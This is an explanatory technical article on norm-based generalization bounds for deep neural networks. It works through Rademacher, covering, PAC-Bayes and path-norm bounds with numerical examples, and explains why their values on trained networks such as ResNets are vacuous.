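# Norm-based generalization bounds and implicit regularization in deep networks: why the bounds are loose and rarely guide architecture design

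## What is a generalization bound, and what would make one useful?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights so that the network gives right answers on a collection of examples, the training set. People usually want the network to generalize, which means giving right answers on examples outside that set. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved the field's founding result in 1971.

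Deep networks, which stack many layers of weights, are typically overparameterized. This means they can fit the training set in many different ways, usually because they have more weights than examples. Older bounds that grow with the number of weights then give no information. Many theorists therefore turned to norms, which measure the size of the weights rather than their number. They hoped that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss, would find small-norm solutions without a penalty term for large norms. Such a preference is called implicit regularization. The resulting bounds are correct, but their values on real networks are mostly far too large to be informative. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that designers of learning algorithms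 do not use such bounds directly.

### What the theorem guarantees

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input. Its training error is the fraction of the n training examples that it mislabels. Its test error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source, which researchers estimate using examples they kept out of training. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. A network with no training errors and a test error of 14% has a gap of 0.14.

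In a typical bound, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the random draw of the training set, and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) describes δ as the chance that the bound fails because of an "unusual" training set. If δ is 0.01 and someone trains a network on each of thousands of independent training sets, the inequality should fail for at most about one in a hundred of them. The theorem assumes that all examples, old and new, come independently from one fixed distribution. It usually assumes nothing about what that distribution is, which makes the guarantee very general but also makes the bound looser.

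### From one classifier to a whole class

Start with a single classifier that somebody fixed before seeing any data. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin, wrong or right, and the training error is an average of n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a gap of at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). This is why held-out data estimate test error so well. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the test error exceeds the held-out error by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

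The same inequality can't validly be applied to a trained network and its own training set. Nagarajan (2021) explains why in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. Every classifier has its own set of bad samples, on which its error differs a lot from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that a random sample is unlikely to be bad for any given classifier, but it does not identify the bad samples. Training looks for a classifier that does well on the sample at hand, so it may easily choose one for which that sample is bad.

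The simplest repair is to cover every classifier that training could return. Let H be a finite class of classifiers, fixed in advance, with |H| members. The union bound, which is just the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, gives

P(some member of H has a gap ≥ ε) ≤ |H| · exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving again, with probability at least 1 − δ every member of H satisfies

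gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The inequality holds for whatever the training algorithm picks from H. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the version that also limits how far the training error can exceed the test error, which replaces |H| with 2|H| and barely changes the bound's value.

The ln|H| term accounts for the search over H, and Zhao interprets it as a description length. Specifying one member of H takes log₂|H| bits, and ln|H| is about 0.69 times that number. For a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, the description takes 32 million bits, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is √(22,000,000/100,000), or about 15. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what we already know.

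We can also run the calculation backwards. To guarantee a gap of 0.1 from the same 50,000 examples, ln|H| can be at most about 1,000 (ignoring the δ term, which is tiny here). The entire network must then be specified in about 1,440 bits, or 180 characters of plain text. Compression bounds rely on the fact that a trained network often has a much shorter description than its raw list of weights, but guaranteeing this gap would require compressing 32 million bits to about 1,440.

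### Measuring a class without counting it

The finite-class bound is the simplest case of uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. If the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite and so is ln|H|, so theorists need another measure of how rich the class is.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. For networks of simple on-off units with p weights, Zhao shows that it grows no faster than p log p. The resulting bound is informative only when the number of examples is at least on the order of p.

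Rademacher complexity is a more flexible measure, and most norm-based bounds pass through it. Take the n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a fair coin for each to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. Then look for the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those signs, and average the agreement over all the coin tosses:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n)(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ].

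If H contains a single function, there is nothing to search over and the average is 0. If the functions output ±1 and H can reproduce any pattern of signs on these inputs, the average is 1. For ±1 classifiers, the gap is at most Rad(H) plus a small term that depends on δ and shrinks like 1/√n, and this holds for all functions in H at once. Rad(H) improves on the VC dimension because it depends on the actual inputs and can be calculated for a class defined by a limit on the size of its weights.

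### Margins, and why they need norms

A classification network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a larger one means the scores could change more before the prediction became wrong.

Bounds make use of that room through the ramp loss. Choose a threshold γ. An example costs 1 if its margin is zero or less, nothing if its margin is γ or more, and 1 − margin/γ in between. With γ = 10, a margin of 4 costs 0.6. The ramp loss is never smaller than the plain error, which jumps from 1 to 0 at a margin of zero, but it slopes gently where the plain error jumps. That slope matters for the proof. In a two-class problem, where a single score is enough, the theorem reads

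test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + (2/γ) · Rad(F) + a small term in δ and n,

where F is the class of score functions. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as partly wrong. A network that fits its data with large margins gets the best of both.

Multiplying the last layer of a network by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, stress that margins make sense only after suitable normalization, since otherwise one could reach any margin by scaling up the weights. This is why researchers study the normalized margin, which is the margin divided by a product of the layers' norms.

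Two norms of a weight matrix, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm, come up often. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has a Frobenius norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. Its spectral norm is 4, because it stretches (0, 1) to (0, 4) and stretches no vector by a larger factor. The gap between the two norms can be much wider for larger matrices. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 32.

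The spectral norm is also the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Most of the networks discussed here apply the ReLU function between layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two vectors further apart, so two layers with the matrix above have a joint Lipschitz constant of at most 4 × 4 = 16. The true constant may be much smaller.

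### The random-label experiments

In 2016 it was still reasonable to hope that some measure of an architecture (the layout of a network's layers and connections) would show deep networks to be simpler than their weight counts suggest. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did much to end that hope with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They then trained several standard networks on this data without changing the training settings.

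The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. The table gives accuracies in percent for training without weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). The Inception and AlexNet in the table are small versions of the image networks with those names. Both use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A multilayer perceptron connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

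| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy there on random labels, again without retuning. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

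A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has the same value for Inception whether the labels are true or random. If the bound holds whatever the source of the labels, that value must be at least about 0.90, the trained network's gap on random labels. The gap on true labels is 0.14. A sharper proof cannot lower the bound below about 0.90, because the bound must cover both cases and does not depend on anything that differs between them.

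Rademacher complexity has the same problem. It measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, which is nearly what the experiment tested, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must be close to 1 for the corresponding two-class problems. They extend the argument to uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much a training algorithm reacts when one example is replaced, because it too ignores the labels. They also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points with d coordinates each. For CIFAR10 that is roughly 100,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in any network in the table.

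Ordinary training found the memorizing solutions, so Sterkenburg and colleagues take the experiment to show that even the part of the class that training reaches is not simple. Explicit regularization does not save the argument that this part is simple. Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random labels with weight decay on, though AlexNet did not. On the true labels, turning off both weight decay and augmentation lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

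None of this contradicts the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee for every possible distribution requires a simple class, but a rich class may still do well on the distributions found in practice. The experiment narrowed the search for a useful bound. The runs on true and random labels used the same architecture, images, sample size and algorithm, but differed in their labels and trained weights. Nagarajan notes that norms tend to be larger after training on noisy labels than on clean ones, which made them the natural candidates for a bound that could distinguish the two cases.

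Zhang and colleagues were already wary of the idea that a smaller norm goes with a smaller error. They fit the handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark exactly with a minimum-norm linear method, which gave a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a preprocessing step, the norm rose to 390, but the error fell to 0.6%. The comparison is loose, since preprocessing can change the scale of the inputs and so the meaning of the norm.

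### What one may ask of a bound

A useful bound should be below 1, but a bound that meets this requirement can still explain generalization poorly. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) add further requirements. The bound should vary with width and depth as the actual generalization gap does. It should fall at the same rate as the gap as the training set grows, and rise with the share of wrong labels. It should also apply to the network that training produced, not to a compressed or randomized substitute. They found no bound that met all these requirements, and proved that in some overparameterized settings no bound based on uniform convergence can be informative.

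A simple argument supports the requirement about wrong labels. Suppose that even the best possible classifier gets a fraction q of the labels wrong, in new data as well as old, because those labels are pure noise. A network with zero training error then has a gap of at least q, however much data it has seen, so any valid bound on the gap must also be at least q.

Valle-Pérez and Louis add that a bound should reflect differences between architectures and between training algorithms, and be computable in reasonable time. They also accept that priorities depend on the application. Someone searching for an architecture cares most about the trend across architectures, while someone deciding whether to collect more data cares most about the trend with sample size.

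To certify a model, a bound must be small enough to guarantee that the model's error is below some level. A held-out test set is hard to beat for this purpose, because 10,000 examples give a guarantee to within 1.5 percentage points for any network. A bound computed from the training data alone is attractive mainly when labeled examples are too scarce to set any aside.

Held-out data cannot explain why a network generalizes. In Nagarajan's paraphrase, the explanation would be only that the network does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. An explanation should be based on what was available to the training algorithm, and the bound can be off by a large constant factor as long as it rises and falls with the generalization gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) similarly distinguishes a validation set from a meaningful bound, which should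 predict how learning algorithms behave over a wide range of conditions and can inform the design of new ones.

For guiding design, how a bound ranks architectures matters more than how large it is. A bound that is a hundred times too large could still rank two architectures correctly if it is too large by about the same factor for both. Counting weights gives the wrong order for two networks in the table. At 32 bits per weight, the finite-class bound is about 19.1 for Inception and 16.4 for the perceptron with one hidden layer, so it ranks the perceptron as better. But on the true labels, the perceptron's gap was 0.49 and Inception's was 0.14.

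## How does a bound follow from the norms of the weights?

A proof that uses norms instead of the number of weights mainly requires calculating, or at least bounding, the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks whose norms stay below some value. This takes a few lines for a linear predictor. For deep networks, several methods exist, and they give different formulas.

### A linear predictor

A linear predictor computes the score w·x, which multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that every input has a Euclidean norm (the ordinary length of a vector) of at most B, and consider all weight vectors w of norm at most R. The Rademacher complexity of this class is

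Rad = E[ max over w of (1/n)(σ₁ w·x₁ + … + σₙ w·xₙ) ] = (1/n) E[ max over w of w·v ], where v = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ.

The best w points in the same direction as v and has the full length R, so the maximum is R‖v‖. What remains is the average length of v, a sum of n vectors with random signs. The average of a quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square, and ‖v‖² is easy to average. When we multiply it out, every cross term contains a product σᵢσⱼ of two independent signs, which averages to zero. Only ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖² is left, and that is at most nB². So the average length of v is at most B√n, and

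Rad ≤ BR/√n.

The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for inputs with ten coordinates or ten million as long as B and R stay the same. The margin theorem then limits the test error to the average ramp loss plus a complexity term, 2BR/(γ√n), and a small additional term. With inputs of norm 1, weights of norm 10, a margin threshold of 1 and 60,000 examples, the complexity term is about 0.08.

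Hardt and Recht derive the same combination of input norm, margin and √n in two other proofs, one using algorithmic stability and the other (up to a logarithmic factor) using Vapnik's result on the VC dimension of linear classifiers with bounded norm. Theorists hoped to find an equally simple bound for deep networks.

### Peeling off the layers

A ReLU network with L layers and a single output computes

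f(x) = W_L ReLU(W_{L−1} ReLU(… ReLU(W₁x))),

where each Wᵢ is a matrix of weights. Suppose that the Frobenius norm of Wᵢ is at most Mᵢ, and write M for the product M₁M₂⋯M_L. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, limited the complexity of such a class by an argument known as peeling, which removes one layer at a time.

The last layer is a linear predictor whose inputs are the outputs of the layer below. As before, its best choice of weights lines up with a sum of randomly signed vectors. This gives a factor M_L times the average of the largest possible length of

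σ₁ReLU(g(x₁)) + … + σₙReLU(g(xₙ)),

where g stands for the rest of the network. To continue, we have to get rid of the ReLU. It never moves two numbers further apart, and a standard theorem, the contraction principle, implies that applying such a function cannot improve the average match with random signs. But the theorem concerns a signed sum, and here we have the length of one, which is large if the sum is either very positive or very negative. Allowing for both cases doubles the bound. We are then left with the same kind of expression for a network with one layer fewer, multiplied by 2M_L.

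The network's width does not appear in the bound. For a fixed Frobenius norm, the sum is longest when a single unit has all of the layer's norm and the others have zero weights, so the worst case is no worse for a layer of a thousand units than for a layer of one.

Removing the last ReLU leaves a linear predictor, and the total is on the order of 2^(L−1) · BM/√n. The factor of 2 per layer matters little for two or three layers, but for 20 layers it multiplies to about 520,000, even if every matrix has norm 1. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro also showed that an induction of this kind cannot avoid exponential growth with depth. They constructed a class of functions on three data points for which adding a layer raises the Rademacher complexity, even though the new layer's incoming weights have a total size of at most 1.

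### Moving the factor of 2 inside a logarithm

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the peeling argument but applied it to a different quantity. Let Z be the best match with the random signs, so that n·Rad is the average of Z. For any positive number λ,

E[Z] = (1/λ) ln exp(λE[Z]) ≤ (1/λ) ln E[exp(λZ)].

The inequality is Jensen's. It holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. Peeling now takes place inside the expectation. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but these factors collect inside the logarithm:

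n·Rad ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L · E[exp(λM‖v‖)] ) = (L ln 2)/λ + (1/λ) ln E[exp(λM‖v‖)],

where v is again the randomly signed sum of the inputs. The exponential has become a term proportional to L.

The other term is under control because ‖v‖ rarely strays far above its average. Flipping one sign changes it by at most 2B, and a standard concentration inequality turns this into

(1/λ) ln E[exp(λM‖v‖)] ≤ MB√n + λM²B²n/2.

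A large λ makes (L ln 2)/λ small but λM²B²n/2 large. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at λ = √(2L ln 2)/(MB√n). Putting this in and dividing by n gives

Rad ≤ (BM/√n) · (√(2L ln 2) + 1).

For 20 layers, the depth factor is now about 6.3. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) reduces it further by replacing L under the square root with a sum of one term per layer, each at most 1.

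There is reason to expect that a bound need not include depth at all. Golowich and colleagues consider a chain in which every layer after the first is a single unit. If the weights along the chain are positive, the network is equivalent to one ReLU unit with a rescaled weight vector, so its complexity depends only on the product of the norms, however long the chain is. They extend this to general networks by observing that if the product of the Frobenius norms is limited and the network still computes something non-negligible, at least one layer must be close to a rank-1 matrix. A rank-1 matrix passes on a single number, so everything after that layer is close to a function of one variable with limited slope, which is a simple kind of function.

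This bound has no depth factor, but it shrinks as 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is the tighter of the two only when L exceeds √n, which is about 245 layers for 60,000 examples. Golowich and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting the product of the norms is restrictive in practice. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product is at least 2^L, so the bound again grows exponentially with depth.

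Golowich and colleagues show that a proof that uses only the norms cannot remove the product from the bound. For some data and some loss function, the class of networks with these Frobenius norms has a complexity of at least the order of BM/√n, though for more than one layer their construction needs an unusual activation function in place of ReLU. The product of the spectral norms can be far smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms, but they show that a bound based on spectral norms alone must include a factor of √h, where h is the width.

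A bound that multiplies spectral norms across layers must therefore also include something else. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) shows that the Frobenius norm of only the first layer is enough. Combined with the spectral norms of the other layers, it gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the network. But for the simpler class on which that result builds, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the square of the norm limit divided by the desired accuracy.

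### Covering the layers

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use a counting argument to add a different kind of correction. A cover of a class is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within some distance ε of one on the list. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number, N. It replaces |H| in the finite-class bound, which makes counting possible even when the weights are real numbers.

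They begin with one layer. Write ‖W‖₂,₁ for the sum of the lengths of the rows of W, with one row for each unit. If this sum is at most a, and the data entering the layer form a matrix of Frobenius norm b, then a list with

ln N ≈ (a²b²/ε²) · ln(2h²)

is enough to approximate the layer's output on all the training inputs to within ε. The proof approximates W by an average of a few very simple matrices and then counts the possible averages. The width h appears only inside a logarithm.

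The next step is to bound the error in the network's output. Suppose that replacing W₂ with a matrix from its list changes the output of layer 2 by ε₂. Layer 3 can multiply the size of this difference by at most its spectral norm ‖W₃‖, layer 4 by at most ‖W₄‖, and so on, and the ReLUs do not increase it. The resulting error in the network's output is therefore at most ε₂‖W₃‖‖W₄‖⋯‖W_L‖. The errors from different layers add up. The logarithms of the list lengths also add up, because a list for the whole network has to contain every combination of choices.

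It remains to divide the total error ε among the layers so that the combined list is as short as possible. Layers that are expensive to approximate should get a larger share. Solving this small optimization problem gives

ln N ≤ (‖X‖² ln(2h²)/ε²) · (‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖)² · ( Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )³,

where ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm of the matrix of training inputs. The odd-looking exponents come entirely from the division of the error.

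Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool, turns covering numbers into a limit on Rademacher complexity by adding up √(ln N) over all distances ε. Here √(ln N) is proportional to 1/ε, so the integral contributes only a logarithm. Up to logarithmic factors and a small term in δ, the theorem reads

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + B·S/(γ√n),

where S is the spectral complexity:

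S = (‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖) · ( Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Aᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The product of spectral norms is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Dividing it by γ compares how fast the scores can change with how much room they have. (If the activation functions are steeper than ReLU, their own Lipschitz constants join the product.)

The matrices Aᵢ are reference matrices, which can be chosen freely as long as they do not depend on the training data. Since Aᵢ is known in advance, only the difference Wᵢ − Aᵢ needs covering. For example, if a layer's matrix is the 1,000 × 1,000 identity, its rows all have length 1, so with a reference matrix of zero its ratio is 1,000/1. With the identity as the reference matrix, the ratio is 0 and the layer adds nothing to the sum. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero for AlexNet and the identity for residual networks, whose skip connections carry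 a layer's input past it unchanged.

When the reference matrices are zero, the correction still depends on the network's depth, L. Golowich and colleagues point out that each ratio is then at least 1, so the correction is at least L^(3/2), which is about 11 for five layers and 354 for fifty. The theorem has no explicit dependence on the number of classes. Earlier proofs, which analyzed each class's score separately, had an extra factor of the square root of that number.

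### Perturbing the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive a similar formula from the question of how much noise the weights can tolerate. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a randomized predictor, one that draws its weights afresh from a probability distribution. Before seeing the data, fix a distribution P over the weights, the prior. After training, choose another distribution Q, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every Q satisfies

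average test error ≤ average training error + 2√( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) ),

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, and it is zero if the two are equal. It has the same role as ln|H| in the finite-class bound. In fact, if P spreads its probability evenly over a finite class H and Q puts all of it on one member, KL(Q‖P) is exactly ln|H|.

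To apply the theorem, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro let Q be the trained weights plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. For P they take the same noise centered on zero. The divergence is then

KL(Q‖P) = (‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²) / (2s²),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. More noise makes the bound smaller, so s should be as large as the network can bear without changing its predictions.

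Their central lemma limits the damage. If noise adds a matrix Uᵢ to each layer, and each ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖/L, then the output changes by at most

eB · (‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖) · ( ‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_L‖/‖W_L‖ ).

The proof follows the error from the first layer to the last, and each layer stretches the error it receives and adds some of its own. The noise can raise a layer's spectral norm by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L, and L such factors multiply to less than e, about 2.72. With probability at least one half, the spectral norm of the Gaussian noise matrix is at most s√(2h ln(4Lh)) in every layer at once.

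They then choose s so that this change is at most γ/4, which allows them to drop the randomness. If no score moves by more than γ/4, the difference between two scores moves by at most γ/2. A training example with a margin above γ therefore keeps a margin above γ/2 under the noise, and a new example that the original network gets wrong has a noisy margin of at most γ/2. The noisy network can thus stand in for the original on both sides of the inequality. The result is a bound for the ordinary, deterministic network, with a complexity term on the order of

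√( B²L²h ln(Lh) · (‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖)² · Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) / (γ²n) ).

The best s depends on the trained weights, but the prior must be chosen without reference to them. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro therefore repeat the argument for a grid of values of s fixed in advance and combine the results with a union bound, which adds only a logarithmic term.

The PAC-Bayes bound also contains the product of spectral norms, so two quite different proofs give the same main factor. The rest of its formula is weaker than the covering bound's. Bartlett and colleagues show that the PAC-Bayes bound follows from their covering bound, because ‖W‖₂,₁ is at most √h times the Frobenius norm, and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro accept that the covering bound is always at least as good. The PAC-Bayes proof is simpler, though, and others can choose a different distribution for its noise.

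Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro consider a favorable case in which the product of spectral norms, multiplied by B and divided by the margin, is about 1. Even then, their bound beats one based on the VC dimension only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. For L = 5 layers of h = 1,000 units, that factor is about 14. The identity matrix fails this condition because its Frobenius norm is about 32 times its spectral norm. They conclude that norm-based guarantees cannot be expected to improve on weight counting for unstructured random matrices.

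In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) object to putting equal noise on every weight, because a trained network is much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. They let the noise vary by direction and choose its shape to minimize the divergence. Their proof also avoids the spectral norm of the noise matrix, which removes the factor ln(Lh). In the general case, the factor h ln(Lh) becomes h², which is worse for a wide network. If the output is sensitive to only as many directions in each layer as there are classes, the number of classes replaces h ln(Lh). Yi and colleagues note that only the looser general bound is valid when the architecture does not enforce this structure.

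### Rescaling and the path norm

All the bounds so far multiply the norms of separate layers, so their values can change even when the network's function, and therefore its generalization, stays the same. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply all the weights coming into a hidden unit by c and divide all the weights going out of it by c without changing the function.

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

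W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W₂ = (1, 1), so f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

Now rescale the first hidden unit with c = 100. W₁ then has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), and W₂ becomes (0.01, 1).

| Quantity | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the input (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 2 | 100.01 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1.41 | 100.01 |
| Path norm | 2 | 2 |

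The function and its test error have not changed, but the peeling bound, computed from these weights, is now fifty times as large.

Rescaling does not change the path norm, which Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro introduced in a 2015 paper. To compute it, we multiply the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output, then add up the products. This is the L1 version, and others raise the products to a power before adding them. In the example, two routes have nonzero weights, and their sum is 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 before rescaling and 100·0.01 + 1·1 = 2 afterwards. The path norm stays the same in any ReLU network because a route through a hidden unit uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so c cancels.

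A large network has too many routes to list, but the path norm can be computed without listing them. For a plain ReLU network, one can replace every weight by its absolute value and feed in an input of all ones. The output is then the path norm. In the rescaled example, the hidden units produce 100 and 1, and the output is 0.01·100 + 1·1 = 2. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition and this calculation to networks with biases, skip connections and pooling, but not to attention.

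They also compare the path norm with a matching product of layer norms, where each layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any one of its units. The path norm is never larger than this product, and a suitable rescaling makes the two equal. The rescaling in the example raises the product from 2 to 101. If one hidden unit has huge incoming weights but no outgoing ones, and another has huge outgoing weights but no incoming ones, the product is huge even though the path norm and the network's output are both zero.

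Before computing a product bound, one could look for a rescaling of the weights that makes it smaller, because the theorems hold for any weights that produce the function. The path norm makes this search unnecessary because it is the same for all rescaled copies of a network. *Path-SGD* (2015) applies this invariance to training, with an update rule that keeps two networks equivalent if they start as rescaled copies of each other.

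Path-norm bounds have improved in the same way as Frobenius-norm bounds. The 2015 bound has a factor of 2 for each layer. Gonon and colleagues replace the product of these factors with roughly the square root of the depth. Their peeling argument removes one unit at a time, because a network with skip connections may not divide cleanly into layers.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that any function a layered network can compute can be computed with the smallest possible path norm by a network in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. A preference for small path norms therefore gives a designer no reason to compute a feature once and reuse it. They remark that this conflicts with the usual intuition that deep networks work because lower layers learn general features that many later units share.

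### A five-layer example

Take a network with five layers and one output, whose sign gives the predicted class. Let the inputs have norm 1, let each layer have a Frobenius norm of 10, and train on 60,000 examples. These are round numbers and not measurements. The product of the norms is 10⁵, and the depth factor is √(2·5·ln 2) + 1, or about 3.63. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues gives

Rad ≤ 3.63 · 100,000/√60,000 ≈ 1,480.

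Suppose every training example has a margin of at least 10. With γ = 10, the ramp loss is zero and the bound on the test error is (2/10) · 1,480, or about 300. This is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, so reducing it to 1 with the same norms and margin would take about 5.3 billion examples.

The theorem requires limits on the norms to be set before training, but ordinary training imposes none. Golowich and colleagues, like others, apply the theorem to a series of limits, each double the one before, and combine the results with a union bound. The resulting increase in the bound is small compared with the numbers here.

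The weights and the margin enter the complexity term only through the normalized margin, which here uses Frobenius norms. The term is

2 · 3.63/√60,000 ÷ (normalized margin) ≈ 0.03 ÷ (normalized margin),

so it falls below 1 only if the normalized margin exceeds about 0.03. In the example it is 10/100,000, or 0.0001.

Scaling down all the weights does not tighten the bound. Halving every weight divides both the product of the norms and the output by 2⁵ = 32, so a margin of 10 becomes about 0.31. To keep the ramp loss at zero, we have to lower γ by the same factor, which leaves the bound at about 300. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that a norm is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs.

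To raise the normalized margin, the network must produce larger outputs from the same Frobenius norms. An input of norm 1 cannot produce an output larger than the product of the spectral norms, so the normalized margin is at most that product divided by the product of the Frobenius norms. The last layer's two norms are equal because it has a single row. For the normalized margin to reach 0.03, the Frobenius norms of the other four layers can be at most about 2.4 times their spectral norms on geometric average. A matrix that stretches k directions equally and maps all others to zero has a Frobenius norm √k times its spectral norm. If all four layers were of this kind, with the same k, then k could be at most five, regardless of the layers' widths.

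## What happens when norm bounds are computed for trained networks?

Researchers have also computed the bounds using weights from real trained networks, rather than the round numbers in the five-layer example. The simplest test is to compute a bound for one network and check whether it guarantees anything. Even a vacuous bound could rank networks correctly by their generalization gap, or shrink with more data as the gap does. To test this, researchers have trained the same network on training sets of different sizes, and many different networks on the same data.

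### The value for an image network

Gonon and colleagues evaluated their path-norm bound on five ResNets, which are residual networks for classifying images, with 18 to 152 layers. They took trained weights from PyTorch, a widely used software library, and set n to 1,268,355, which is 99% of the ImageNet training images. Their theorem limits the gap, averaged over training sets, to

(4BC/√n) · K · (path norm).

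Here B is the largest absolute pixel value after standard preprocessing, about 2.6. C depends on the architecture and grows roughly as the square root of the depth. K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. It is √2 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

For ResNet-18, C is about 9.4, so the factor multiplying the path norm is 4 · 2.64 · 9.4/1,126, or about 0.088. Treating the network's one max-pooling layer more carefully lowers it to 0.060. For ResNet-152, the two values are 0.23 and 0.13. The cross-entropy of a ResNet on its ImageNet training data is typically between 1 and 2, and the generalization gap is of similar magnitude. The bound is therefore informative only if it is around 1, which for ResNet-18 requires a path norm of about 10 or less.

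| Network | Factor (lower version) | Path norm (L1) | L2 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.060 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10² |
| ResNet-34 | 0.072 | overflow | 1.1 × 10² |
| ResNet-50 | 0.082 | overflow | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| ResNet-101 | 0.11 | overflow | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-152 | 0.13 | overflow | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

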